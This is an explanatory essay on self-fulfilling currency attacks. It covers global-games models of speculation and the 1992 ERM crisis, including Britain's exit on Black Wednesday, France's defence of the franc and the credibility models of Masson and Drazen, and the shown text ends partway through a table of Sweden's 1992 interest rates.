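Earlier models of self-fulfilling attacks do not explain why an attack comes in one month and not another. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Morris and Shin (1998) write that, by most accounts, speculators could have broken the European pegs at any time in the two years before they did. They attribute the models' failure to explain timing to a simplifying assumption, that every speculator knows the exact state of the economy and knows that all the others know it too.

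In their model, each speculator decides whether to pay a fee to sell the currency, without seeing what the others do. If enough people sell, the government abandons the peg and the sellers gain the size of the devaluation. If too few sell, they lose the fee. Suppose the fee is 4%, and the government would abandon the peg even without an attack once the gap passes 12.2%. When the gap is below 4%, even a successful attack loses money. When it is between 4% and 12.2%, and speculators all know its exact size, it would make sense for them either to attack together or to leave the peg alone.

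Suppose each speculator has a slightly different estimate of the gap, wrong by up to a tenth of a point. Someone whose estimate is 12.4% knows that the peg is finished and sells. Someone at 12.2% thinks it may well be finished and expects people with higher estimates to sell, so sells too. That gives someone at 12.1% a reason to sell, and the same reasoning carries on to lower estimates. A second chain of reasoning starts from small gaps. People who see a gap below 4% never sell. Those just above 4% would gain almost nothing by selling and expect few others to sell, so they hold back as well. Morris and Shin proved that the two chains meet at a single threshold, above which speculators attack and below which they don't.

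Suppose the peg breaks if half of the speculators sell. A speculator whose estimate of the devaluation is exactly at the threshold for selling is equally likely to be more or less pessimistic than most of the others, and so gives the attack a 50% chance of success. Selling is worthwhile if half the devaluation covers the fee, so a 4% fee puts the threshold at 8%. Raising the fee to 5%, perhaps with a tax on currency trades, would raise the threshold to 10%.

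More money in speculators' hands makes a peg fall sooner, although Morris and Shin conclude that the amount hardly matters when information is precise. They apply these even odds to every case, but by their own equations the odds are even only when half of speculators must sell to break the peg. If a quarter is enough, the odds are three in four and the threshold drops to 5.3%.

With a gap of 10% and a fee of 4%, the attack is certain, so the crisis is no longer arbitrary. It is still unnecessary, because the peg would have survived if everyone had stayed out. A lack of common knowledge prevents that better outcome. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. To be sure that the gap is below 12.2%, a speculator needs an estimate below 12.1%. To be sure that everyone else is sure, the speculator needs an estimate below 11.9%,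 since other people's estimates can be 0.2 points higher. Each further layer lowers the required estimate by another 0.2 points, so no estimate is low enough for all of them.

Heinemann and Illing (2002), in *Speculative attacks*, found that the single threshold survives under a wider range of assumptions about what speculators know, even when speculators can react to sunspots, which are random signals unrelated to economic fundamentals.

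Morris and Shin concluded that a government under suspicion should make its good news as public as possible. They thought the $40 billion rescue that the Clinton administration announced for Mexico worked more because everybody saw it than because of its size.

Later work showed that public information can also help an attack. In 2006, Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, started from the same kind of model but gave speculators a public signal as well as their private ones. There is a single outcome only if

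private noise ≤ 2.5 × (public noise)²

where noise is the typical error in a signal, on a scale where both outcomes are possible over a range one unit wide. (The 2.5 is the square root of 2π.) If the public signal is good enough, people can predict one another again and both outcomes return.

So far this only qualifies the earlier result, because better private information still restores a single outcome. But much public information comes from market prices, which reflect what traders privately know. In Angeletos and Werning's model, people trade an asset before deciding whether to attack the peg. Well-informed traders bet more heavily on what they know, so the price reveals more. The noise in the price is proportional to the square of the noise in their private information.

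Suppose the constant of proportion is 1. If private noise is 1, the noise in the price is also 1 and the limit is 2.5. Private noise is below the limit, so there is only one outcome. If private noise falls to 0.5, the noise in the price falls to 0.25 and the limit falls to about 0.16. Private noise is now above the limit, so both outcomes are possible. Better private information has therefore restored the uncertainty that Morris and Shin expected it to remove.

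The result depends on the price becoming informative quickly enough as private information gets more precise. If some noise in the price never goes away, very precise private information leads back to a single outcome. Still, speculators watch prices during a crisis. Angeletos and Werning mention Argentina in 2001, where the forward price of the peso and the level of bank deposits publicly worsened all year.

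### Speculators who can start a run

If the difficulty for speculators is acting together, a large and famous speculator might solve it. Krugman's example was George Soros, the fund manager who bet against sterling in 1992, and he called such speculators "Soroi".

A large speculator could raise interest rates directly by selling large amounts of the currency. Krugman doubted that this matters much, because the evidence suggested that it would take more money than even Soros had, and governments can trade on a larger scale. But the sale could itself be the sunspot. Other investors would only need to think that enough people will sell when Soros does, even if they don't think he knows anything they don't. A speculator could then bet against a currency, publicize the bet, and profit when the peg fell. If such speculators were always effective, every peg in the example would fall as soon as its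 gap passed 8.2%, whatever its prospects. Investors who expected this might sell before the speculators did.

Krugman saw a problem with his own account, in which large speculators determine when attacks happen. If everyone knows that Soros can bring down a currency, nobody will let him bet against it cheaply. Obstfeld added that a speculator would struggle to keep such power. The speculator could provoke a run on a sound currency such as the Austrian schilling, quietly buy Austrian debt while it was cheap, and then announce that the defences had proved too strong. People who had been fooled would stop following. Obstfeld also noted that even if large speculators did determine the timing, the attacks they started would still be self-fulfilling.

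### Why both sides claimed the data

Two sets of findings dominated the argument over whether real crises had been self-fulfilling. The first came from *Speculative Attacks on Pegged Exchange Rates*, in which Barry Eichengreen, Andrew Rose and Charles Wyplosz studied 22 countries between 1967 and 1992. They defined an attack as a large movement in exchange rates, interest rates and reserves. All three matter because a government that defends its peg successfully loses reserves or raises interest rates while the exchange rate hardly moves. They then compared the economy around each attack with its behaviour in calm periods. For the ERM countries, they could not reject the hypothesis that the main economic indicators behaved much the same in both.

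Their follow-up, *Exchange Market Mayhem* (1995), also looked at what happened after crises. In Krugman's summary, many crises followed large deficits, rapid credit growth or poor trade figures, but many others, including those in the ERM, did not. In the unexplained cases, governments did not loosen policy over the next eight quarters in a way that would have justified the attack. Investors had mostly failed to foresee these crises.

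Rose and Svensson (1994), in *European Exchange Rate Credibility before the Fall*, found hardly any loss of credibility in interest-rate data for the ERM currencies before August 1992. By interest parity, a premium of 1% a year on a currency that would lose 15% if devalued means that investors saw only about a one-in-fifteen chance of a devaluation that year.

Obstfeld and Rogoff took this as evidence for self-fulfilling crises. If investors were rational and still gave a devaluation such low odds, it must have been unlikely. An unlikely event normally needs a large shock to explain it, and they could find none big enough. A rare sunspot, meaning a random event that shifts expectations without changing fundamentals, could also explain it. Obstfeld (1995) wrote in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* that recent econometric evidence seemed to support the practical importance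 of such mechanisms.

Krugman thought investors' failure to demand a risk premium was an equal problem for both sides, since they should also demand one if a currency can fall at any moment to a self-fulfilling attack. He also argued that in the newer models an attack succeeds by making the government change its policy, so a failure to find any change after the crises counts against those models too. He suspected that the indicators were too crude, since they do not measure how much patience voters have left. He also thought there had been shocks, above all the Danish vote against the Maastricht Treaty.

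Krugman's own explanation was that investors had been short-sighted. He noted that several economists, including himself, had forecast trouble in the ERM well before it came. Obstfeld asked how short-sighted investors could carry out the long backward calculation that Krugman's argument requires. Krugman had acknowledged this problem in the paper, writing that short-sighted markets wreak "havoc" with both kinds of model.

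Economists also dispute whether the economies were steadily declining. In *Expectations Formation and the 1990s ERM Crisis*, Beeby, Hall and colleagues (2001) argued that Britain's troubles had built up over three or four years, which fits badly with models where a single large shock tips a country from one outcome to the other. They proposed a model in which people form expectations from past experience, so that the length of a slump matters as well as its depth. Their account supports Krugman's view that the economies were declining, but it conflicts with his theory, in which people reason backwards from the future. Obstfeld replied to evidence of this kind that any recession looks like a downward trend until it ends.

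Mexico's crisis was just as hard to interpret. Kehoe blamed the devaluation of December 1994 on political shocks and government policy, but he thought the debt crisis that followed was self-fulfilling. The government had to keep selling new short-term bonds to repay the old ones. Because investors feared a default, they bought only $143 million of the $1.5 billion in bonds offered at three auctions, which made default much more likely. Peter Garber, who with Robert Flood had simplified Krugman's first model, replied that foreign investors had sold little in the months before the collapse. He argued that the run on the peso was led by large Mexican banks and other insiders, who were the most likely to know that something was wrong.

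Garber also explained why more data of the same kind would not settle the matter. When one economist attributes an attack to arbitrary fear, another can attribute it to a reasonable forecast of looser policy or a bank rescue, and either cause would produce the same data. Krugman quoted a remark he attributed to the economist Jeffrey Frankel, that the secret of empirical work is to define your hypothesis so that a failure to find anything counts as support for it. Krugman thought both sides had done this.

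The French franc comes closest to a test, because France could have devalued and did not. After heavy speculation in the summer of 1993, European governments widened the bands within which their currencies could move, so the French government could have let the franc fall much further if it had secretly wanted to. The franc dipped below its old floor for a while and then recovered, and two years later it was worth about as much in marks as before. The Belgian and Danish currencies did the same. Krugman had argued that France had every reason to want lower interest rates, and unemployment there was high, but the government evidently valued its place in the planned monetary union more. Speculators still forced it to give up the narrow band.

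## Sterling's exit from the Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992

In an earlier attack, in September 1992, speculators sold first the pound and then the franc. Britain left the ERM in a day, while France successfully defended its peg. Both governments had reason to want lower interest rates and both could borrow foreign currency, so comparing them is a fair test of how much a government's willingness to defend its peg matters.

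### Joining to bring down inflation

Britain joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism on 8 October 1990 at a central rate of 2.95 marks to the pound. Sterling could move 6% either side of that rate, so its floor was a little under 2.80 marks. Inflation was 10.9%. Governments had tried wage and price controls, then targets for the money supply, then an unofficial link to the mark, and inflation had come back each time. Alan Budd, the Treasury's chief economic adviser from 1991 to 1997, describes joining as in a sense an admission of failure in *Black Wednesday* (2005), because ministers had not found a monetary policy of their own that worked.

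Treasury officials warned of the risks in November 1985, shortly before Nigel Lawson, then Chancellor, first formally proposed joining. Peter Sedgwick, one of those officials, wrote about the warning in 2023 for OMFIF, a think tank that follows central banks. The officials expected intervention to be of little use in a crisis, because the flows out of sterling could be "potentially vast", and they thought interest rates might have to rise very sharply. Foreigners' sterling holdings in London had grown from $6.2 billion in 1973 to $42.4 billion. Lawson called the analysis flawed, but his own paper for Margaret Thatcher, the Prime Minister, accepted that Britain should coordinate with the Bundesbank, the German central bank, before joining. She vetoed the idea. Britain joined five years later without an agreement with the Bundesbank on coordination, and it cut its interest rate by a point on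 the same day.

By then Germany was reuniting. Its government paid for this largely by borrowing, and the Bundesbank kept interest rates high to stop the extra spending from causing inflation. The spending and the high rates roughly offset each other in Germany, but other ERM members had to match the rates without the extra spending. Krugman describes the result as a fall in output that was necessary only to maintain the peg. Samuel Brittan, a *Financial Times* columnist who had supported membership, admits in his reply to Budd that he and nearly everyone else on his side missed this. In his view, the mark stopped being a suitable anchor once reunification became likely, after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989.

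British output fell by 1.4% in 1991 and hardly grew in 1992. Over the two years of membership, unemployment rose from 1.7 million to 2.8 million and inflation fell to 3.6%. The government cut its interest rate in steps to 10%, but inflation fell faster, so the real cost of borrowing rose from about 3% when Britain joined to more than 6% just before it left.

Raising interest rates to defend the pound would have increased voters' mortgage payments almost at once, because most British mortgages had variable rates. On a loan of £50,000, a rise from 10% to 15% adds £2,500 a year in interest. The Conservatives had made home ownership one of their main promises and had won an election in April 1992.

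Some of the people responsible for the policy had stopped believing in it. Jonathan Portes, who wrote speeches for the Chancellor, Norman Lamont, recalls in the policy journal Juncture (2012) that he and Lamont's private secretary wrote a private paper in the spring of 1992 arguing that the pound was overvalued. They suggested devaluing within the ERM, persuading Germany to raise the mark, or leaving temporarily. The French government ruled out raising the mark because it would have meant devaluing the franc. By Portes's account, Lamont broadly agreed with the paper, told them to forget it, and asked for a speech making the best possible case for membership. Portes was writing from memory 20 years later, after events had favoured his side of the argument.

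Budd doubts that the entry rate was the problem, because from 1997 the pound settled again at around 2.95 marks, the rate at which it had joined. Derek Scott, later an economic adviser to Tony Blair, answers in another of the replies that no rate stays right for long. Scott's point matters more for the peg's survival. The government was under strain in 1992 because the pegged rate differed from the rate it wanted during a recession, and the pound's value five years later does not change that.

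### Three days in September

In *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, Naef (2022) reconstructs the crisis from the Bank of England's archives. His sources include the currency dealers' daily reports and a note that William Allen, who ran the Bank's intervention, wrote from memory four days later.

Currency dealers were calm about sterling until very late. Danish voters had rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June, and investors spent the summer selling other currencies, above all the Italian lira. At a meeting of finance ministers in Bath on 4 and 5 September, Norman Lamont, the British chancellor, pressed Helmut Schlesinger, the Bundesbank's president, to cut German interest rates. Schlesinger said only that he saw no immediate need to raise them. Lamont told the press that this was a firm promise. Three days later, at a meeting in Basel, Schlesinger refused to let other central bankers repeat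 that claim. He wanted a realignment, a joint change in several of the pegged exchange rates.

On Sunday 13 September Italy devalued by about 7% and Germany cut its interest rates by between a quarter and half a point, but no other country devalued with Italy. Governments skipped the committee meeting that normally settled changes in exchange rates, because it might have raised the question of the franc's value a week before France's referendum on the Maastricht Treaty.

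On Monday the dealers noted that the market now saw sterling as the next candidate for devaluation. On Tuesday the Prime Minister's office put the chance of a realignment at "zero", the pound fell 1.16%, and the Bank of England spent $788 million supporting it. After the London market closed, Schlesinger told two newspapers that a broader realignment would have worked better and that he could not rule out further pressure. News agencies had the story by eight that evening. The Bank of England telephoned the Bundesbank, whose staff said the story was unauthorised but did not deny it.

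| 16 September | What happened |
|---|---|
| Overnight | The pound falls through its floor in New York or Asian trading |
| 8 to 9 am | The Bank spends over £1 billion (about $1.8 billion), some of it openly, to impress the market |
| 9:45 am | The usual time for announcing a rate change passes without one |
| 11 am | The government raises its interest rate from 10% to 12% |
| 2:15 pm | It announces a further rise to 15%, to take effect the next day |
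| 4 pm | The Bank tells other central banks that Britain is leaving the ERM for the time being |
| 7:30 pm | Lamont announces the exit and cancels the rise to 15% |

By the evening the Bank had spent about $22 billion. Naef thinks the missing announcement at 9:45 mattered a great deal, because traders took it as evidence that ministers were arguing about whether to hurt mortgage holders. The interest rate rises were also small relative to the risk of devaluation. Five extra percentage points a year are worth about 0.4% a month, which, by the interest-parity condition, compensates investors for a one-in-24 chance of a 10% devaluation within the month. By mid-morning most investors presumably thought the chance was far higher. The rise to 15% reduced the number of pounds the Bank had to buy, but the pound stayed at the bottom of its permitted range.

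Allen records that the Bank advised the government to leave the ERM during the day and that ministers did not take the advice. As long as Britain remained a member, the rules obliged the Bank to keep buying sterling. Brittan blames pro-European ministers, who fought to save British membership while the losses mounted. Britain asked its partners to suspend the whole ERM temporarily so that it would not be leaving alone, but the French government could not accept this days before its referendum.

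Naef attributes Britain's exit partly to an inability to continue, concluding that the currency market had become too big for the Bank of England. Traders around the world exchanged some $880 billion of currency a day, about 40 times what the Bank spent. But that figure covers every currency and every kind of trade, most of which had nothing to do with sterling, and the Banque de France successfully defended the franc in the same market the next day with a larger intervention. Britain's own reserves had run out. Government papers released in 2018 and reported by The Herald put them, net of borrowing, at $18 billion before the crisis and minus $16 billion after it. The Bank had nevertheless kept intervening with borrowed money, as Sweden's central bank did that autumn.

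### What the pressure index can show

Naef compares the strain on different currencies with an index. It combines three signs of an attack, much like those that Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz used: how much the currency fell that day, how far its interest rate stood above Germany's, and how much the central bank spent supporting it. To put them on one scale, he subtracts the average of each and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies:

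pressure = (fall − average) / usual variation + (rate difference − average) / usual variation + (support − average) / usual variation

If a currency's fall is two standard deviations above normal, its interest rate difference is one above, and its central bank's purchases are four above, the index is 7.

Naef calculated the index for 12 European currencies from 1986 to 1995. Sterling's reading on Black Wednesday, 16 September, was the highest for any of them, at 35 standard deviations from an average day. It had been 1.5 on the Monday and 2.5 on the Tuesday, lower than on 25 August. Italy, Spain and Portugal had looked far more likely to have a crisis.

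Two of the reading's three components measure government actions. If ministers had stopped defending the pound at eight in the morning, the Bank would not have spent $22 billion or raised interest rates. The reading would have been much lower, even though the peg would still have ended. The record figure therefore reflects how hard Britain defended the peg that day as well as how hard speculators attacked it. The low readings beforehand show that few people were selling, but an untested peg produces the same low readings as a trusted one.

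It is also unclear how calm those weeks were. According to Treasury figures in The Herald, the Bank sold almost $40 billion over August and September. Subtracting the $22 billion for Black Wednesday leaves about $18 billion for other days, which is hard to reconcile with dealers seeing no real pressure, unless the two totals count different things.

Naef then asks what would have happened if Schlesinger had kept quiet. He uses a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several series from their own and each other's recent past. He gives it the data for 1992, removes the British index after 15 September, and has it estimate the next 12 days from the mark's value against the dollar, the difference between British and German interest rates, and the pressure on France, Italy, Portugal and Spain. The model predicts substantial pressure on sterling, but far less than the actual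 spike. Naef urges caution but reads the result as a sign that only the interview would have driven Britain out at that point.

The model cannot support so strong a conclusion. It was fitted to months when nobody had launched a full attack on sterling, so it would have predicted no attack whatever the cause. If the trigger had been a bad opinion poll from France, deleting the same days would have produced much the same forecast. The model also used as an input the pressure on other countries after 16 September, which was partly a result of sterling's collapse. Finally, it does not predict how ministers would have responded to the pressure it forecasts.

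The timing is better evidence. Sterling was under moderate pressure when the London market closed on Tuesday and below its floor when it opened on Wednesday, and Naef found no other event in the records for those hours. Schlesinger has since said he regrets the remark, but points out that George Soros had already bet against the pound. Naef replies that Soros had met Schlesinger in Basel the week before and come away convinced that the pound and the lira would fall. The interview very probably explains why the attack came that night, but not why Britain gave in to it, since its call for a general realignment threatened the franc too.

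### Why France held

The Banque de France spent $35 billion between 17 and 25 September, more than 1.5 times what the Bank of England had spent on Black Wednesday. Then the selling stopped, and over the next 23 trading days the bank bought back almost exactly what it had sold. Naef estimates from closing prices that it made a profit of about 1 billion francs, or $215 million.

Successfully defending a peg costs little because the central bank can later buy back the foreign currency it sold. Suppose a central bank sells 280 marks for £100. If the peg holds and the pound recovers to 2.85 marks, it can buy the marks back for about £98. If the peg breaks and the pound falls to 2.45 marks, buying them back costs about £114. A government that is certain to keep the peg can therefore spend freely to defend it, but one that may abandon the peg stands to lose more with every pound it buys beforehand.

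Krugman argues that the usual indicators were irrelevant to whether France had a reason to leave the Exchange Rate Mechanism. France had lower inflation than Germany, a smaller budget deficit and an overall trade surplus. But if the two countries start out identical and Germany then borrows heavily and raises interest rates, France has to match the rates, so its economy slows, its inflation falls and it imports less. France then looks healthier than Germany, even though it is the country with a reason to leave.

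German help is a more serious candidate. The Bundesbank bought £809 million of sterling on Black Wednesday, but Naef finds that it never supported the pound beyond what the ERM's rules required. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Bank of England's governor, complained to Schlesinger afterwards that the Bundesbank had bought sterling only on Britain's account and had made clear that it would not use its own money. France received more support. But German support could delay a devaluation only for as long as the Bundesbank chose to provide it. Germany spent over $4 billion on the lira on 3 and 4 September, and Italy still devalued nine days later. The Bundesbank then stopped helping Italy, relying on a long-standing understanding with the German government that it need not intervene without limit.

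Naef suggests that pressure on the pound might have eased if Britain had still been in the ERM when French voters narrowly approved the Maastricht Treaty on 20 September. That is possible, but the Banque de France was still selling reserves five days after the vote.

Naef puts most weight on political commitment, and the other evidence supports this. France wanted a single currency, and leaving the ERM would have put that at risk. Britain had joined to reduce inflation, and had largely done so by September 1992. Germany needed France but not Britain for monetary union, so French commitment also helps to explain the German support. Brittan adds that the ERM had changed while Britain was deciding whether to join. Members devalued from time to time in the 1980s, but after a committee under Jacques Delors recommended a single currency in 1989, they meant to do so rarely or never. According to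 The Irish Times' *Case for Europe is more than economic*, Treasury officials later admitted that they had not understood how much Europe would sacrifice for monetary union.

Lamont (2012) objects to the idea that the ERM ejected Britain. He calls the episode the implosion of a system and notes that other countries also spent nearly all their reserves. He is right that German reunification strained all the members, but he counts France among the countries that shared Britain's experience, even though France stayed in the ERM throughout.

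### What the defence cost

For years the government would not say how much of its reserves it had used to defend the pound. Ministers told Parliament, in answers printed in Hansard's *Currency intervention*, that using reserves was an exchange of assets and not public spending, and that revealing the amount would affect the market. The first claim is correct, because the Bank received pounds when it sold dollars and lost only as much as those pounds later fell in value. The second was convenient for the government, whose published figures showed reserves falling by just $2 billion because the Treasury had covered much of the shortfall with undisclosed contracts to buy foreign currency and return it later. The papers reported by The Herald describe Lamont as increasingly anxious about the concealment.

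The usual figure for the loss, measured as of February 1994, is £3.3 billion. It comes from the Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005), which the government released under freedom-of-information law. Officials compared the actual value of the reserves with what they would have been worth if the Bank had never intervened, according to Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*, which gives the loss in dollars as $4.9 billion. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The Bank sold almost $40 billion, or about £22 billion, over the two months, and a 15% fall in the pound on that amount is £3.3 billion.

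Most of the other figures differ because they count something else:

- Estimates of £10 billion to £30 billion make sense only if all or much of the currency sold was lost for good.
- During the crisis itself, The Independent put the loss at up to £1 billion, but it could allow only for the pound's fall that week, of 5% to 10%.
- Another minute, the Treasury's *The cost of intervention* (2005), gives $4.19 billion, for the period from August 1992 to April 1993.
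- The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn* apparently adds £800 million of trading losses to the £3.3 billion. That looks like double counting. Officials reckoned that the Treasury had missed a gain of about £2.4 billion by not keeping its dollars while the pound fell, and this plus the £800 million already comes to nearly £3.3 billion.

Lamont's own estimate of the loss is about £3 billion. He says one calculates it by dividing the reserves spent by the percentage fall in the pound, but he must mean multiplying.

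A minister told Parliament in 1994 that no unambiguous estimate of the cost was possible, because the result depends on when the Bank rebuilds its reserves and at what price (Hansard, 1994). This is fair, so each figure needs a date. The figures measure the cost of delaying the exit and exclude the damage that high interest rates did to the economy. Most of the cost of delay was avoidable, since the Bank had done only 8% of Black Wednesday's buying by nine in the morning. The Treasury papers suggest that ministers would have done better to withdraw as soon as the crisis broke.

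### Recovery and the argument over credit

In a speech that summer, Lamont had warned that leaving the ERM would bring higher wages, higher inflation and therefore higher interest rates. Portes, who helped write the speech, concedes that almost all of it turned out to be wrong. The government cut its interest rate to 7% by the end of 1992 and to 5.25% by February 1994. The pound fell below 2.50 marks. Unemployment peaked at just under 3 million around the end of 1992 and then fell for years. Underlying inflation, which leaves out mortgage interest, dropped below 3.5% in January 1993 and was still between 1.5% and 3.5% when Budd gave his lecture almost 12 years later.

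On 8 October 1992, three weeks after the exit, Lamont wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government would target inflation directly instead of an exchange rate. The Chancellor and the Bank's governor would meet every month to discuss interest rates, and the Bank would report on inflation every quarter. From April 1994 the government published the minutes of the monthly meetings (Bank of England, *Operation of monetary policy*, 1994). In 1997 a new Labour government gave the Bank the power to set interest rates.

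The damage from leaving the mechanism was political. Support for the Conservatives in Gallup's poll fell from 43% in September 1992 to 29% in October, and they lost the next election heavily. John Major, the Prime Minister, wrote a resignation letter, but colleagues talked him out of sending it.

Budd argues that Britain gained from joining the ERM as well as from leaving it. Bringing inflation down required keeping interest rates high well into a recession, and he doubts that ministers would have done so given the choice. He compares Lamont to Ulysses tied to the mast. Because investors believed in the peg until its last week, they also expected lower inflation, which made inflation less painful to reduce. Lamont and Brittan agree with Budd.

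Scott accepts only part of this. He attributes the fall in inflation to the high interest rates, which he says had taken effect long before September 1992. He grants that politicians might have given in sooner without the ERM, but he says this is a much narrower argument than supporters of membership made at the time, and that they found it only in hindsight.

The monetarist Tim Congdon, Budd's harshest critic, rejects the whole case. Britain brought inflation down from a peak of 26.9% in 1975 to about 5% in 1985 by controlling the money supply, without a peg, and has kept it low without one since 1992. He sees no reason why Britain could not have done the same in 1990.

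The years after 1992 support Congdon's argument less than he thinks, since keeping inflation at 3% is easier than getting it there from 10%. His earlier example is better, but inflation was back above 10% by 1990. Congdon blames Lawson for dropping the money-supply targets in 1985, which rather supports Budd's view that British governments did not stick to policies they were free to change.

Budd's claim that the ERM held interest rates up is a weaker part of his case. In 1992 a commentator in The Independent argued that from October 1990 to October 1991 the ERM had let rates fall faster than they would have outside it, and that it had tightened policy only since the start of 1992, and only slightly. Budd cannot rule out that rates would have followed the same path without the ERM. If so, it mainly helped by lowering inflation expectations, which rose again as soon as Britain left. The slump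 helped keep prices down afterwards. The Treasury estimated that in 1993 the economy was producing about 4% less than it could.

### A failure or a correction

The exit corrected Britain's economic policy. The peg had reduced inflation but was now prolonging a recession, and leaving it allowed the economy to recover. Some officials saw this quickly. A letter among the released papers, the Treasury's *The Exchange Rate* (2005), calls the devaluation a blessing in disguise, though the writer was also considering how and when to rejoin.

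The peg failed as a promise, and ministers made the failure worse. They denied any chance of devaluation the day before it happened, stayed in when their own central bank advised leaving, and eventually left on terms that speculators set. Budd calls the exit a classic case of time inconsistency, the problem that Kydland and Prescott described, and says that Britain joined and left at the right times by luck rather than skill. The policy worked because investors believed that Britain would stay and Britain then left. No government could announce such a plan in advance, because investors who knew that it would leave once inflation was down would have had no reason to trust the peg.

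Portes, by contrast, thinks governments lose credibility by clinging to policies that cannot last, and that investors do not admire a government merely for never changing its mind. Events after September 1992 mostly support his view, but the outcome depended on having a replacement for the peg. Budd remembers saying at a lunch in the City of London that summer that leaving would completely destroy Britain's credibility. His host replied that it would depend on what replaced the ERM. The inflation target that replaced it was also a public promise that anyone could check, and it suited the country's needs in a recession as well as in a boom.

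Budd still thinks that investors might remember 1992 if Britain ever pegged its currency again. No government has tried.

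## Why a tough government can still have a doubtful peg

Investors may doubt a peg because they distrust the government, or because they think even a determined government will abandon it if unemployment rises high enough. An investor who believes the finance minister intends to keep the peg may therefore still sell the currency in a deep recession.

Masson (1994), in *The Credibility of the United Kingdom's Commitment to the Erm*, tried to separate these doubts for Britain's two years in the ERM. He measured credibility by the gap between British and German long-term interest rates. He then used a model to estimate how much of the gap came from doubt that the government was truly committed, and how much from doubt that even a committed government could keep bearing the unemployment. The first doubt fell steadily during membership, but the second grew as rising unemployment made the peg harder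 to keep.

The method can only divide up doubts that investors actually have. In *Credibility, Reputation, and the Mexican Peso Crisis*, Agénor and Masson (1999) applied the same split to Mexico and found no significant rise in devaluation fears before the peso collapsed in December 1994.

### When firmness makes a peg less believable

Earlier models of credibility focused on the policymaker's preferences. In them, a government that accepted a recession to keep its word showed that it was tough, so people trusted its next promise more. *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers* (Masson and Drazen, 1994) added the state of the economy. In its model, the policymaker keeps the exchange rate fixed in good times but devalues if unemployment passes a limit, so the peg has an escape clause.

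Suppose a shock raises unemployment and the government holds the peg anyway. People learn that it will tolerate this much unemployment without devaluing. But some workers who would have found jobs after a devaluation are still unemployed a year later, so a smaller shock can then push unemployment past the level the government will tolerate. Masson and Drazen conclude that when unemployment persists, a tough policy now may make the peg less credible later.

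A two-period example with invented numbers shows both effects. A weak government devalues if unemployment exceeds 8%, and a tough one if it exceeds 10%. In a normal year, unemployment is equally likely to be 6%, 7%, 8%, 9% or 10%, so a weak government has a 40% chance of devaluing and a tough one has none. This year unemployment is 10%, two points above average, and the government holds the peg, so everyone now knows it is tough. The chance that it devalues next year depends on how much of the extra unemployment remains.

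| Investors' earlier belief that the government is tough | Chance of devaluation if untested | After a defence, if no extra unemployment remains | If one point remains | If both points remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 4% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

If one point remains, the defence helps a government that investors had thought was probably weak, because the chance of devaluation falls from 36% to 20%. It hurts a government they already trusted, for which the chance rises from 4% to 20%. In this example, holding firm raises credibility only if

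chance that the government is weak × 40% > points of unemployment remaining × 20%

The left side is what investors still had to learn about the government, and the right side is the lasting damage from the defence. A government with an excellent reputation therefore has the least to gain from proving itself again. The example leaves out fear of devaluation, which raises interest rates and wage demands and so would make every devaluation more likely.

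Drazen (2003), in *Interest Rate Defense against Speculative Attack as a Signal*, makes a similar distinction in a model with many degrees of toughness. Governments differ in how much they would lose by abandoning the peg, and speculators cannot observe this loss. In each period, governments whose loss would be below a cutoff give up the peg, and the cutoff depends on conditions. When a government defends its peg, speculators can rule out losses below that period's cutoff. This tells them nothing if conditions were so mild that no government would have given up. A defense in severe conditions shows that the government would defend the peg again in the same conditions, though perhaps not in worse ones.

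Drazen concludes that making large sacrifices for a reputation makes sense if the government expects the strain to pass. If the strain is largely permanent, the defence wastes resources, and he thinks this describes Britain in the early 1990s. Masson's estimates fit that judgement, since investors became surer of the government's commitment but this did not save the peg.

Masson and Drazen tested their argument on the interest-rate difference between France and Germany. If only reputation mattered, tough French policy should have reduced the extra interest that investors demanded for holding francs. The data instead supported their prediction that toughness could make the peg less credible later. But the evidence comes from one pair of countries, and the later effects of tough policy are hard to separate from the effects of the troubles that prompted it. A peg that loses credibility also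 isn't necessarily about to end, since the franc survived the attacks of 1992 and 1993 without a devaluation.

### Attacks that test a government's resolve

Krugman compared the harm from keeping a peg with the harm from leaving it, and assumed that everybody knew both. In practice, outsiders have to guess what a government thinks it would lose by leaving, and Krugman admits that he misjudged governments in both directions in the 1990s.

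He therefore supposed that the exit cost might be low (C₁), with probability p, or high (C₂). The gap between the pegged rate and the rate the government would prefer is widening, and speculators know it. By the same backward reasoning as before, they must attack by the time even a government with the high exit cost would give in:

((a + b) × gap)² > C₂

They may attack earlier, as soon as

((a + p × b) × gap)² > C₁

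At that point only a government with the low exit cost would leave the peg, so investors expect a devaluation of p times the gap. This expectation raises interest rates just enough to make such a government leave.

In an example with a = 1 and b = 0.5, as before, the exit cost is equally likely to be 150 or 300. The first attack comes when the gap reaches 9.8%. If the exit cost is 150, the government devalues. If it is 300, the government raises interest rates and keeps the peg, and investors stop expecting a devaluation for a while. A second attack succeeds when the gap reaches about 11.5%. If the gap widens by a quarter of a percentage point a month, the peg lasts about seven months after the first attack.

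Krugman calls the first attack "probing," although no speculator is trying to learn anything, and each is only making a bet that looks profitable. A probing attack also requires investors to seriously doubt the government. If they saw only a one-in-ten chance that the exit cost was low, the first condition would not hold until the gap reached 11.7%. The second condition would already hold by then, so there would be a single attack.

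Krugman used this to answer Obstfeld and Rogoff, who had written that the attack on sterling would certainly have succeeded a month earlier. We now know that British ministers would give in, but speculators did not know it in August 1992. Krugman pointed to Sweden, where one attack failed in September and another succeeded in November.

His model assumes that the defence does no lasting damage, so the gap widens at the same pace with or without it. Masson and Drazen's argument suggests that a defence can do lasting damage. If the first defence added one point to the gap, it would gain three months instead of seven.

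### Sweden's two defences

Sweden was outside the ERM, but in May 1991 it pegged the krona to the ecu, a basket of European currencies. Finland had a similar peg for its currency, the markka, until it let the markka float on 8 September 1992. Money then poured out of Sweden, and the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, raised its marginal rate. This was the rate commercial banks paid to borrow from it overnight (Library of Congress, 2022).

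| 1992 | Marginal rate |
|---|---|
| 8 September | 24%, up from 16% |
| 9 September | 75% |
| 14 September | 20% |
| 16 September | 500% |
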